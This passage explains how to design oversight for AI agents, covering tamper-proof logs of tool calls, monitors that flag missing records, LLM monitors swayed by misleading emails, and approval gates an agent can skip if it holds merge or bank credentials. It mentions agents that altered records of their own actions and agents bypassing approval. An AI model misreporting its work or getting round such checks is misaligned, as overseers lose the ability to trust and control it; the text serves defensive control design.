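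Records need protection from distrusted models too. Anthropic's case studies include agents that altered records, so an operator should not rely on an agent's own report of what it did. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the calls the agent makes, with their arguments and effects, and never reads the agent's account. Its approval screen shows the user's restriction word for word. An outsider can still influence what appears in such a log, for example by causing a payment attempt, but neither the outsider nor the agent can remove the entry.

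A monitor should flag missing records rather than assume the action is safe. Here, the monitor returns "unknown" if it cannot trace a file's history, and the gate then blocks the action. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the monitor detected 64% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. Blocking the unknown cases kept harm low, with eight harmful runs out of 120, but the agent completed only 77% of harmless runs.

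Language models make weak independent monitors because the text they read can influence their verdicts. A monitor that can approve payments also has an edge to the payment tool. If the bookkeeping agent's explanation leads it to approve a payment, the monitor becomes another step on the route from the inbox to that tool. A monitor that can only stop payments is safer. A misleading email could make it miss a fraud or block payment of a genuine invoice, but could not make it send money.

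The check's decision also has to control whether the action happens. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes code and needs a person's approval before merging it into a project. If the agent holds the credential for merging, it can call the merge service directly and skip the approval, so the credential has to stay with the software that verifies the approval. In the company's case, the bookkeeping agent should submit payment requests without holding the bank password. Otherwise the graph must include a second edge from the agent to the bank, and the 25 checked requests no longer form a cut.

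An approval must also apply to one exact action. If the reviewer approves £900 to one supplier and the agent then changes the amount, the software should treat the changed payment as a new request. *Guarded Commits* notes that GitHub's approval rules tie an approval to a particular set of code changes but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the policy in force at the time. With a similar gap at the company, a payment approved on Monday could go out on Friday after the supplier had reported its account stolen, unless the software checked the supplier list again just before paying.
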